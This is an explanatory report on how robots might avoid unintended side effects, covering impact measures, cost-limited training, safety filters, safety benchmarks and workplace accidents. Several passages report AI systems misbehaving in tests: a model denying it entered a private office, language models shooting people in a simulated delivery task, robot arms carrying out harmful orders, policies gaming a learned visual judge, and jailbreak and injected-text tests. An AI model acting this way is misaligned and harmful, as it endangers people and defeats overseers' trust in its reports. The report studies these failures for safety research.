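Researchers have tested impact measures mostly in simulated worlds, where the program is given the contents of every square and one of the available actions is to do nothing. A physical robot must rely on camera images, and any action it takes could affect its surroundings. One team has used a real robot arm to test a side-effect penalty learned from human feedback, but there seem to be no physical trials of the more general measures. Roboticists mostly use methods for avoiding outcomes that someone has specified in advance.

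### Doing nothing with a hot pan

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) requires the designer to choose a baseline action, as Overman and Bayati describe. The choice is easy in a gridworld like the one Tong and colleagues built, which has a "noop" action for staying still.

Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil past a cook. "Doing nothing" could mean cutting power to the motors, which might drop the pan. It could mean holding every joint still, which leaves hot oil at chest height beside someone who may turn around. It could also mean repeating the last command, which carries the pan into a wall. If the designer chooses the power cut, AUP compares every action with a future in which the oil is on the floor. Because AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, it would penalize the robot for putting the pan down safely.

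*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a dataset for training robots not to injure people, uses a strict "no-op" criterion in its safety evaluation. Refusing to move is a sensible response to a dangerous instruction if the robot's hands are empty, but it may not be if the robot is already holding a pan.

The best reply is to use a fallback routine as the baseline, such as "put the pan back on the hob, then stand still". *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows something similar, since a baseline policy can supply its reference action. Makers of balancing robots already need routines like this for safe stops. But engineers would have to check the routine for each kind of load, because a surface that suits a parcel may melt under a hot pan.

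Short time steps cause a further problem. A robot that issues ten commands a second changes very little with each one, so the penalty for a step is a tiny difference between two estimates. Suppose estimation errors add 0.01 to the penalty at each step. The formula uses absolute values, so these errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. At the packing bench, a 20-second short route would have a penalty of 2.43, with 2.0 from errors and 0.43 from spilled coffee. A 25-second long route would spill nothing but have a higher penalty of 2.5, all from errors. Comparing whole skills, such as "put down the mug", would greatly reduce the total error, because a job made of five skills would add only 0.05.

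### Which changes should the robot track?

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) trained a simulated household robot with two cameras. Each image has 384 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 258,048 numbers. If a cloud passes over a skylight, most of those numbers change. If someone turns a box cutter so that its blade faces outwards, perhaps a few hundred change. A penalty on changes in the image would therefore be far larger for the cloud than for the exposed blade.

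If a robot tracks only a few facts, they can leave out the one an impact measure needs. In a simulation by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, a robot dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room. The robot tracks only its position and whether it is pushing the box, so no impact measure based on those facts alone can detect the dirt.

A learned representation is a compromise between the two. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated test in which a neural network compressed the robot's observations into 544 numbers. The network learned which information to keep by being trained to reconstruct the original observations. A network trained this way could easily lose a thin blade, because the blade takes up few pixels.

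Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are more likely to identify a blade as important. *ShieldVLA* (2026) has such a model score scenes against a written safety rubric, so nobody has to label the safety cost of each moment by hand. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method's total safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

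Learned judges can also miss side effects. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a drawer task using rewards from networks that score the robot's work visually. With one such network, Robometer, the success rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but failures involving the wrong object rose by about 11. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success at least as much without increasing wrong-object failures. The robot had apparently learned to do things that Robometer scored as success.

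Some facts don't appear in any image. Gao and colleagues point out that a gripper can be closed without holding an object securely, so a robot may need touch sensors as well as a better camera model.

### Predicting what will happen

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that practical systems were a long way from having models rich enough to avoid side effects in general. Robots now have better models, including world models, which are neural networks that predict what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action. Nakamura and colleagues trained world models on recordings that included successes, random movements and unsafe demonstrations. With one of these models, a robot arm could predict when pulling on an open bag of Skittles would spill them, which would be very hard to calculate from the physics of each sweet.

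These predictions work best over short periods. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues limited imagined sequences to 25 steps of 0.05 seconds each, or 1.25 seconds in total, to keep the model from drifting too far from its training data. To predict that the packer will cut her hand in the supply bin 20 minutes later, a model with the same step length would have to predict 24,000 steps ahead. A model that predicts events such as "someone takes tape from the bin" would need far fewer steps, but it would have to represent how people use the bin.

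Unfamiliar objects are a more basic problem. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can "hallucinate" when it lacks knowledge, which makes its safety estimates too optimistic. A robot that has never handled a soft bottle of drain cleaner might predict that a firm squeeze will do no harm. If the robot estimated its uncertainty, it could avoid squeezing the bottle even if it didn't know what was inside. It would probably also refuse to handle many harmless objects the first time it encountered them.

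Learning by trial and error is much less practical on a physical robot than in simulation. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that feedback from physical attempts is expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. In SafeLife, the AUP agent explored at random for 100,000 steps just to learn its auxiliary goal. At one action per second, a physical robot would need about 28 hours of random movement, which would be unacceptably dangerous near an open box cutter.

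World models and vision-language models have made some of the problem easier. A robot can now learn to predict a common spill a second before it happens, and it can often recognise a dangerous object. Delayed harm and unfamiliar materials remain difficult, and a general penalty would be most useful in those cases.

### A hundred boxes and one blade

A robot with better predictions still needs a way to judge which changes are bad. Suppose it moves a hundred sealed boxes one metre each, then turns an open cutter so that the blade faces the packer. A penalty on distance moved would count 100 metres for the boxes and almost nothing for the cutter. Relative reachability would probably have the same problem, because putting a hundred boxes back takes much longer than turning one cutter round.

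An impact measure could penalize harm relative to a reference action, as *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* does. In the paper's invented example, four patients each face two treatment decisions. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of the cases. Replacing the second surgery with medication lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate. The method could therefore ignore the boxes and penalize the blade.

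To use it at the packing bench, someone would have to define an outcome for the packer, such as whether her hand is cut, and the robot would have to estimate what would have happened to her otherwise. The paper tested the method on simulations and HIV treatment data, which include measured outcomes for each patient. A warehouse robot normally has no such record of the people around it.

### Trials on real hardware

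The February 2026 journal version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to testing an impact measure on a physical robot. A Kinova arm carried a plush toy and a rigid box across a table to two bins, with fragile and sturdy objects in the way. Thirty people taught it which collisions to avoid. Depending on the question, they approved or rejected an action, picked the safer of two actions, or pushed the arm to a better position. The robot learned to predict whether an action would have no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, then replanned its route with a penalty based on the predicted severity.

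When the program chose both the situations to ask about and the type of question, the average penalty was 3.83. It was 11.55 when the situations were random and 10.50 when the type of question was fixed. An earlier method scored 5.00, about one standard error worse than 3.83, so that difference could be due to chance.

The trial shows that a learned penalty can guide a real robot arm, but the experimenters had removed most of the difficulty. They divided the table into squares with tape and told the robot which squares held an obstacle and whether it was fragile. Every side effect was an immediate collision, so the robot did not have to notice an unexpected kind of damage or predict an injury later in the day.

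Two searches of preprints from mid-2024 onwards and one general web search found no trial of relative reachability or AUP on a physical robot. So few searches could have missed one, particularly if the researchers used another name for the method. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) described the early results as promising for some types of side effect, with important challenges unsolved.

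Some physical robots have learned useful rules for avoiding collisions without any impact measure, but only after hitting something. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a mobile robot turned on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. From then on, its program checked the area the base would sweep on every turn. Another robot hit a camera with its elbow, and afterwards it kept to natural arm postures and stayed away from the cameras.

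### Training under a cost limit

To prevent such accidents in advance, roboticists can give the training program a cost for each kind of unsafe behaviour and a limit on the expected total. Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a VLA. The training program looks for the policy *π* that solves:

maximize *J*(*π*), subject to *C*ᵢ(*π*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every cost type *i*

*J* is the expected task reward, *C*ᵢ is the expected total cost of type *i*, and *b*ᵢ is its limit. During training, a multiplier *λ* sets how much the costs count. *λ* rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, much like the multiplier in Overman and Bayati's method. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that remained after ordinary reinforcement learning.

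The simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for each violation, of which there are five types:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturbing fragile objects near the one it is handling
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The table compares training on task reward alone, training with the safety costs subtracted from the reward, and training with a cost limit.

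| Task | Measure | Task reward only | Costs subtracted | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Success | 82.2% | 75.0% | 86.5% |
| | Average cost | 12.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Pick up | Success | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| | Average cost | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | Success | 60.5% | 45.0% | 63.7% |
| | Average cost | 43.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |

Over the three tasks, the cost limit reduced violations by 84% compared with ordinary training, and the success rate rose slightly. But the robot still averaged about eight violations per attempt when it had to find an object and pick it up. The limit applies to an average, so a single attempt can go far above it. Brushing against a wall also counts as much as knocking down a knife, although the method could weight violations differently.

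Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the robot had learned to avoid dangers outside the five types. They had GPT-4 examine unsafe behaviour and suggest new categories, such as misusing electrical appliances and getting stuck in doorways. Costs in the new categories were 0.53 with the limit and 11.14 with ordinary training. But the original five types already covered between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category, so the test gives little evidence about dangers that nobody had listed.

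The rule for dangerous equipment checks whether the robot has touched anything on a list that includes gas, a handsaw and a grenade. If drain cleaner isn't on the list, the rule doesn't penalize touching it. The rule for precarious objects is much more general. The simulator gives every object a tiny push, records which ones move, and then puts everything back. This needs no list and finds a badly placed mug as easily as a knife. However, nobody can push and restore every object in a real kitchen.

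When the researchers trained the robot in single rooms without the hazardous features, its average cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. They also ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking things up. The paper includes videos of this but doesn't report a failure rate.

### Filtering commands as the robot moves

Training can make unsafe commands rarer, but a VLA may still produce one. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective and adds a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs.

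A control barrier function is one way to build such a layer. The engineer writes a function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter then allows only commands for which:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

So *h* may fall quickly while it is large but must level off as it approaches zero. The constant *α* sets how cautious the filter is. Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.3 metres from a packer who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them, *h* is *d* − 0.3, and with *α* = 1 per second the arm may approach at no more than *d* − 0.3 metres per second. At 0.8 metres the limit is 0.5 metres per second, so a command to approach at 0.4 passes unchanged. At 0.5 metres the filter cuts that command to 0.2, and at 0.3 metres it stops the approach.

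If the sensors are accurate and the motors can carry out the filter's commands, the arm never leaves the safe set, whatever the policy outputs. This is a much stronger assurance than a limit on average cost. But the engineer has to define the danger in quantities the robot can measure, which is easy for distance and hard for spilled sweets. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) notes that many safety filters focus on avoiding collisions.

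Nakamura and colleagues extended filtering to spills by learning what failure looks like. They labelled observations as safe or failed and trained a classifier to give each state a score *ℓ*, which is negative after a failure. The filter then calculates a value for every state:

*V*(*s*) = min(*ℓ*(*s*), max *V*(*s*′))

Here *s*′ is the state that follows an action, and the maximum is over all available actions. Suppose nothing has spilled and *ℓ* is 0.4, but the robot has yanked the bag so hard that even its best action leads to a state worth −0.2. *V* is then −0.2, which means a spill is coming whatever the robot does, so the filter has to take over before that point.

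This filter cut failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation alone. On the physical arm, it let a person steer freely except when a movement would have spilled the Skittles, which it corrected. It also worked with bags of other colours. But people had to supply examples of spills before the filter could prevent one. A filter of this kind is normally built to prevent a fixed set of failures, although *AnySafe* (2025) describes a way to change the constraint while the robot is in use.

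All these methods need some description of the unwanted outcome, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary:

| Method | What people must supply | What it would take to catch an open cutter in the supply bin |
|---|---|---|
| Training under a cost limit | Costs and limits | A cost for exposed blades, and training scenes that contain them |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the safe set | A measurement of whether the blade is exposed |
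| Learned failure filter | Labelled examples of failures | Examples of open blades in bins |
| Penalty learned from feedback | Judgements of the robot's actions | Someone who notices the cutter and objects |
| AUP | A baseline action and auxiliary goals | A goal that the open blade interferes with |

AUP's designer also has to make choices in advance, which reduces its advantage. AUP still needs less detail from the designer when damage blocks many goals at once, as a flooded floor does. For a blade in a bin, it looks more promising to have a vision-language model score compliance with a broad written rule about exposed edges.

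### Changing the surroundings

People can also reduce side effects by rearranging the room instead of changing the robot's policy, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. The robot plans its task and shows a person a few sample routes. The person estimates the side effects and picks the change whose benefit most exceeds its cost. The change stays if it reduces the side effects and the robot can still do its job acceptably.

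In their box-pushing simulation, dirtying the rug carries a penalty of 5. Covering the rug carries a penalty of 0.2 per square, and removing it carries 0.4 per square. Suppose the robot would dirty a ten-square rug once. Covering the rug would add a penalty of 2 and leave a net benefit of 3, while removing it would add 4 and leave a net benefit of 1. The person should therefore cover the rug, which works even if the robot has no concept of a rug.

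In this simulation, five or fewer sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented the side effects. Feedback on individual actions achieved almost nothing unless the robot could generalize from it, because the robot often replaced a forbidden action with one that was just as bad. In a second simulation, with up to 300 self-driving cars, changes such as filling potholes helped every car at once, whereas feedback required someone to oversee each car.

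The researchers also asked people whether they would make such changes, and analysed 180 responses for each setting. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and about 64% of those said they would pay $10 for it. The robots in the survey were hypothetical, and people may be less patient with a real one if they have to replace the sheet every month.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein cite Amazon's warehouses as evidence that small changes can help robots. Amazon adjusted the layout, covered skylights and redirected the air conditioning. *Inside the Amazon Warehouse Where Humans and Machines Become One*, a 2019 WIRED article excerpted by MacSurfer, explains that glare could confuse the robots' sensors and a downward draught could blow light packages off the conveyor belts the robots carried. These changes mainly helped the robots do their job, although keeping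 packages off the floor also prevents a side effect. People still watched the robots on screens and dealt with problems such as packages of liquid.

Putting up a fence is another way to change a robot's surroundings. Fortune (2024) described large robot arms sorting parcels in a fenced-off part of an Amazon warehouse in Mt. Juliet. The fence protects people from the arms no matter what controls them, but it couldn't protect a packer from a robot that clears the packer's bench, because that robot has to work on the same side of the fence.

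As with learning from feedback, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein do not intend environment shaping for safety-critical side effects. Someone also has to recognise the side effect in the sample routes. A person who watched the robot put the cutter in the bin might notice only that the bench was tidy. If they did notice the blade, the best change would probably be to switch to the self-retracting cutter from the hazard table, which removes the danger without requiring the robot to recognise a blade.

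## How often do learned robots cause unintended harm in safety tests?

In one simulated benchmark from 2026, four robot-control models broke a safety limit in 21% to 49% of attempts, including some where they finished the task. The researchers built the scenes to contain hazards, so these rates don't show how often such a robot would hurt someone in actual use. Tests on physical robots have mostly measured other things, such as whether a robot refuses a dangerous order.

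### What a success rate leaves out

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google's newest VLA as the company's most capable, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the system had a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz, but that figure does not account for side effects.

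Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) split the success rate into four outcomes in *ForesightSafety-VLA*. At the packing bench, the robot achieves a safe success if it clears the bench without causing harm, and an unsafe success if it clears the bench but hits the packer's wrist. Stopping with the mug still on the bench is a safe failure, and spilling the mug and then stopping is an unsafe failure.

These outcomes record whether the robot crossed a limit, but not how close it came the rest of the time. The benchmark therefore also calculates a cumulative safety cost. At each time step, a program works out a margin *q* for each type of hazard, such as the gripper's distance from a hot pan minus the smallest distance allowed. A negative *q* is a violation. Any *q* below a small buffer *ε* adds to the cost:

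cost of one step = *g*(max(0, *ε* − *q*))

The function *g* gives deeper intrusions a larger penalty. Suppose the gripper must stay 10 cm from the pan, the buffer extends another 5 cm, and *g* returns the depth in centimeters unchanged. A robot that passes 12 cm from the pan is 3 cm inside the buffer, so 20 steps at that distance add up to a penalty of 60. A robot that stays 16 cm away gets no penalty. Both attempts would count as safe successes, but in the first, a small slip would be more likely to cause a burn.

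Lyu and colleagues also count risk exposure time, the number of steps in which *q* is below the buffer. In one attempt at lifting a pot, the robot succeeded but spent 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard. It was too close to the heat for about 40% of the attempt but never crossed the heat limit.

### Four models on 66 simulated tasks

The benchmark contains 66 tabletop tasks. The researchers took ordinary tasks and added hazards such as hot cookware, tightened the limits on force and clearance, or required steps in a certain order. Their 13 hazard categories fall into three groups:

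- physical: too much force, heat or electricity, too little clearance, the robot's two arms coming too close together, and steps in the wrong order
- language: instructions that are unsafe, contradictory, ambiguous or hijacked by added text
- vision: poor lighting or confusing materials, a changed viewpoint, hidden objects, and printed patterns designed to mislead the network

The table shows results for the physical hazards. OpenVLA-oft is a VLA, RDT and DP produce movements by gradually refining random noise, and ACT imitates demonstrations.

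| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Any violation | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 21% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 36% | 0.29 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 42% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 49% | 0.39 |

OpenVLA-oft had a success rate of 48% and ACT had one of 32%, but these rates include runs that broke a safety limit. Such runs made up one in eight of OpenVLA-oft's successes and three in eight of ACT's.

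In this test, clumsier robots were more dangerous, even though they got less done. When ACT failed, it broke a limit 54% of the time, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-oft. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends heavily on how well a model sees and controls its movements, and that filters added afterwards won't be enough. Four models are a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and none of them is among the newest.

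Heat was the hardest physical hazard to handle. OpenVLA-oft safely completed 35% of the tasks involving heat and ACT completed 12%, compared with 47% and 27% of the tasks where the main danger was doing things in the wrong order. Keeping a gripper away from a hot surface takes precise spatial judgement, as would moving a full mug past the packer's arm.

The benchmark also monitors negative side effects, including contact with protected objects, signs of a spill, and moving unrelated objects too far. The last is essentially a simple impact measure, used to test a robot instead of training it. However, the published scores don't report side effects separately, and someone still had to decide which objects to protect.

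### Changing the layout, the wording and the view

Lyu and colleagues then varied ten of the tasks and tested five models, including π0 and π0.5, two VLAs that did better than OpenVLA-oft. Changes to the layout, such as extra hazards and narrower gaps, reduced safety the most, and every model got worse at each level of difficulty. Ordinary rewording of the instructions made little difference, but safety fell sharply when they were ambiguous, asked for something unsafe or contained injected text.

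Poor images raised the safety cost before they had much effect on the number of safe successes, so someone who monitors a robot by its results could miss the growing danger. For example, a smudged camera could bring the arm closer to people while the daily count of packed orders hardly changed.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, but measured only whether they completed their tasks. Seven models completed 79% to 97% of simulated tasks under normal conditions and 40% to 63% when the researchers disturbed the images, instructions, sensors, movements or surroundings. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most, to about a third of the usual rate on average, and putting an irrelevant object on the table lowered it the least, to 78% of the usual rate.

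That seems to conflict with the finding that layout matters most. The two teams made different changes, with Lyu and colleagues adding actual hazards and leaving less room to avoid them. What each team measured probably also explains part of the difference. A robot can knock over an extra object and still finish its task, so the object may have little effect on success.

### Arranging a scene to provoke harm

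*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with SafeVLA, tested six models in simulated scenes designed to make a robot likely to do something unsafe while following a harmless instruction. The models behaved unsafely in 65% to 95.5% of attempts on average. Most of the unsafe outcomes happened while the robot was working on its task, and few came from models that had stopped functioning.

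These percentages describe a worst case. They show that unsafe behaviour is easy to find if someone looks for it, but they don't measure how often such scenes occur by chance.

They also complicate the idea that better models are safer. π0.5, one of the strongest models in the other tests, had the highest rate, and the original OpenVLA, one of the weakest, had the lowest. This may be partly because some unsafe outcomes required several steps, which a weak model often failed to complete. A more capable robot could therefore have fewer accidents in ordinary scenes but still be more likely to complete a dangerous sequence of actions.

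The researchers also built a safeguard that monitors a model's internal signals and intervenes when they suggest trouble. It reduced unsafe outcomes by up to about 60%, so the signals seem somewhat useful for predicting them.

### Do models react when something goes wrong?

*Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) examined whether three VLAs react internally as harm unfolds and whether their movements also change. The study used 1,506 computer-generated videos in which a household robot causes harm, for example by dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire. The models received one frame at a time, always with the instruction "complete the household task".

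Each network turns a frame into long lists of numbers. The researchers measured how unusual the change from one frame to the next was, compared with changes in calm frames from before any harm was visible. Leaving out a small technical correction, the score is:

*Q* = √Σ((*δ*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)/*σ*ⱼ)²

*δ*ⱼ is the change in number *j*, *μ*ⱼ is its average change in calm frames, and *σ*ⱼ is how much that change normally varies. For example, if two numbers have an average change of 0 and *σ* values of 1 and 2, then changes of 3 and 4 give a *Q* of √(9 + 4), or about 3.6.

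In the parts of the models that process images and language, *Q* rose as the harm approached and peaked when the harm became visible. *Q* changed less in the part that generates movements.

But a falling mug also changes the image, whether or not the fall is harmful. When Vo and Phung compared only frames with similar amounts of movement and visual change, the apparent sensitivity to danger shrank to about a third of its original size, so about two thirds of it was a response to movement or visual change. The remaining third might reflect harm, but could also come from other differences between the frames. GR00T N1.7 was a partial exception, because its language signals stayed unusual after the harm even with time, visual change and type of danger held constant.

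To study movement, the researchers reconstructed the positions of the gripper and the harm in a simulator, then looked at the first action each model chose. Their measure *R* is the reduction in distance to the harm divided by how far the gripper moved. If the gripper moves 5 cm and ends up 4 cm closer, *R* is 0.8. In most settings, the models moved the gripper mainly towards the harm. In one of the two sets of videos, X-VLA moved it towards the harm, away from it and sideways about equally often.

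Moving towards harm isn't always wrong, since a person would also reach for a dropped knife or a burning stove's off switch. The harm usually happens at the object the robot is handling, so a robot told to complete its task would probably go there anyway. Vo and Phung didn't compare these movements with movements from frames without danger, and they accept that they can't tell from the results whether danger changed what the models did. The study still suggests that nobody should count on a VLA to back away by itself.

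### From hospital records to test questions

The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects short accounts of injuries from hospital emergency departments. Google DeepMind drew on them to build ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether AI models understand everyday physical danger. This is a sensible way to find hazards that engineers wouldn't list, because each account describes a real injury.

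In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe how they produced test material from sources such as accident records. For example, if a record says that a man slipped on spilled detergent while carrying a box, a test question could describe detergent in a walkway and ask how badly someone might be hurt, or what would happen if a robot left it there. ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark, covers rare injuries better than the first and adds computer-generated videos, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

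ASIMOV also tests written rules. Researchers call a set of general rules for a robot's behaviour a constitution, after the rules that some companies use to train chatbots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes the original benchmark as checking whether a model's high-level decisions respect safety rules based on human consensus. At the packing bench, one rule might be "never leave a sharp edge where someone may reach without looking". A tester could then describe the cutter and the supply bin and see whether the model rejects the plan, as people would.

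ASIMOV-2.0 adds rules about a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much it can lift or how far it can reach. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model broke these rules at least 30% of the time when it had to combine the limits with physics and images. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well behind the best models.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the paper on ASIMOV-2.0, found that models performed differently on text than on images or video, and that smaller models or those with less time to think usually did worse. Both problems matter more for a robot than for a chatbot, since a robot works from cameras and can't pause for long while its arm is moving. The paper expresses the hope that AI systems will eventually meet the reliability ratings used for safety functions. A model that faced one safety decision an hour and got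 30% wrong would fail at least 300,000 times as often as one of those ratings, performance level d, permits.

Google has since released two more versions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the model that plans a robot's work and supervises its VLA. The test measures whether that model refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. The announcement gives no scores. The latest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 and tests whether people can trick a robot's model into ignoring its safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, but a robot that resists such tricks may still cause harm by accident.

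Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that the planning model can now detect spills and slips from live video during a task and stop a robot when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. An integrator would therefore still need a separate protective stop.

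### Knowing the danger and avoiding it

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations, presenting each both as a written description and as a task for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly when they read a description. They did much worse when they controlled the robot, often because they misunderstood what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

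Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Such denials would matter for accident records, because investigators may rely on a robot's own account of what it did. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in the real world.

VLAs have a similar problem. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes HazardArena, a benchmark that pairs safe and unsafe tasks requiring the same movement. The models carried out both. A VLA that has learned to put things into containers may put a cutter into a supply bin as readily as a roll of tape.

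General-purpose language models can now also control robots, and the best of them don't all behave alike. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models on a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. Their only instruction was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, and Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. If a model shoots no one in 30 runs of a scene, its true rate of shooting could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

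The clearest numbers on physical hardware come from RoboHarm, in which researchers told two-armed robots to do five plainly harmful things. The robots ran on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or a robot-control model called MolmoAct2. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives a higher rate than these counts allow, since 22 refusals leave at most 93%. RoboHarm tests whether robots obey harmful orders, and a robot that refused all five could still cause unintended harm during a harmless task, such as by leaving a blade in a bin.

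### Counting every change that nobody permitted

Software researchers have a stricter way to count side effects that doesn't require a list of hazards. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user permits, and any other change except minor bookkeeping counts as collateral damage. If the user asks an AI agent to move one meeting and it also emails the guests, the email counts as damage even if nobody minds.

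Eleven language models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those runs caused damage. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward "the" email when two emails matched. The right response to these requests was to ask for clarification, so the test counted any change as damage and automatically counted the goal as met. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs that caused damage was 4.1%.

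At the packing bench, the permitted changes would be four objects moving to four places. Putting the cutter in the supply bin would count as damage because the bin isn't one of those places, even if nobody had anticipated that someone could get cut. Nudging the tape by a centimetre would also count, because SABENCH measures whether a change was permitted, not how severe it was. A computer records every change an agent makes to a calendar, but nothing records every change to a bench, so a camera would have to detect the cutter in the bin before it could be counted.

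### What the scores imply for accident rates

Only two of these results come from physical robots, and neither counts unintended harm:

| Source | Where the test ran | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Simulation | Violations of set safety limits |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulation | Task success under disturbance |
| Zhang and colleagues (RedVLA) | Simulation | Unsafe outcomes in scenes arranged to provoke them |
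| Vo and Phung | Generated videos and a simulated arm | Internal signals and first movements |
| *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* | Text, images and video | Answers about danger and robot limits |
| Bhamidipaty and colleagues | Text and simulation | Safe and honest behaviour |
| Popular AI, on RoboHarm | Physical robot arms | Refusals of harmful orders |
| EconoTimes, on the Mercedes-Benz pilot | Physical robots | Task success |

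Turning a test score into an injury rate requires several other numbers:

injuries per hour = tasks per hour × share of tasks with a hazard × chance of a violation × chance that someone is exposed × chance that the violation injures them

A benchmark such as ForesightSafety-VLA estimates only the chance of a violation. Suppose a robot does 30 tasks an hour, one task in 100 involves a hazard like those in the test, someone is exposed in one violation out of 100, and one in ten of those people is hurt. With OpenVLA-oft's violation rate of 21%, the robot would cause about 13 injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly twice Amazon's 2024 rate for injuries of all kinds. If only one task in 10,000 involves such a hazard, the rate falls to 0.13, so a robot with the same test score could be dangerous in one warehouse and fairly safe in another.

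The simulated violation rate may be too high for ordinary work, because the researchers put a hazard in every scene and set limits that leave some margin before injury. It may also be too low, because the simulated tasks take place on a tabletop without people moving around it, and attempts usually end when the robot finishes or runs out of time. If the robot left a cutter blade-up in the supply bin, the test would be over long before the packer reached in, so the hazard would count only if someone had written a check for it.

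## Which recorded accidents would each approach have prevented?

Accident reports, unlike simulated tests, show what went wrong in actual workplaces. A careful risk assessment would probably have listed at least part of the hazard in each of eight documented cases. But in five of them there had already been some warning of the danger, so listing the hazard would often not have been enough to prevent the accident. A side-effect penalty might have helped in one case, when a machine punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse.

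The cases cover different mechanisms and don't show how common each one is. The machines predate today's learned robots, so judging whether a penalty would have prevented an accident means imagining a learned policy in the same machine. The conclusions below are inferences from the published accounts, and hindsight makes every hazard look more obvious than it was. Looking for warnings made before the accident is a partial check on that bias.

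### Workers struck or crushed by vehicles

The Ohio worker was reaching under an automated vehicle for a safety switch. Suresh and colleagues classified the vehicle as powered and uncaged, but they don't explain in their summary why its wheel moved. An assessor who listed every control that people have to reach would probably have found this hazard. The designer could then have put the switch on the outside of the vehicle.

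In August 2024, a robotic drive unit hit a man who was walking on the robotics floor of an Amazon warehouse in Colorado Springs. He needed surgery for a broken ankle, according to the injury report reproduced in RecallCheck's *Amazon Fulfillment Center*. The report doesn't explain why he was on the floor while the robots were moving. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found that severe injuries from mobile robots are usually broken legs or feet.

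For a penalty to prevent either injury, the robot would have to detect the hand or ankle, predict the contact and count the injury as a loss. If it could detect the person and predict the contact, a simple rule to stop would be enough without a penalty.

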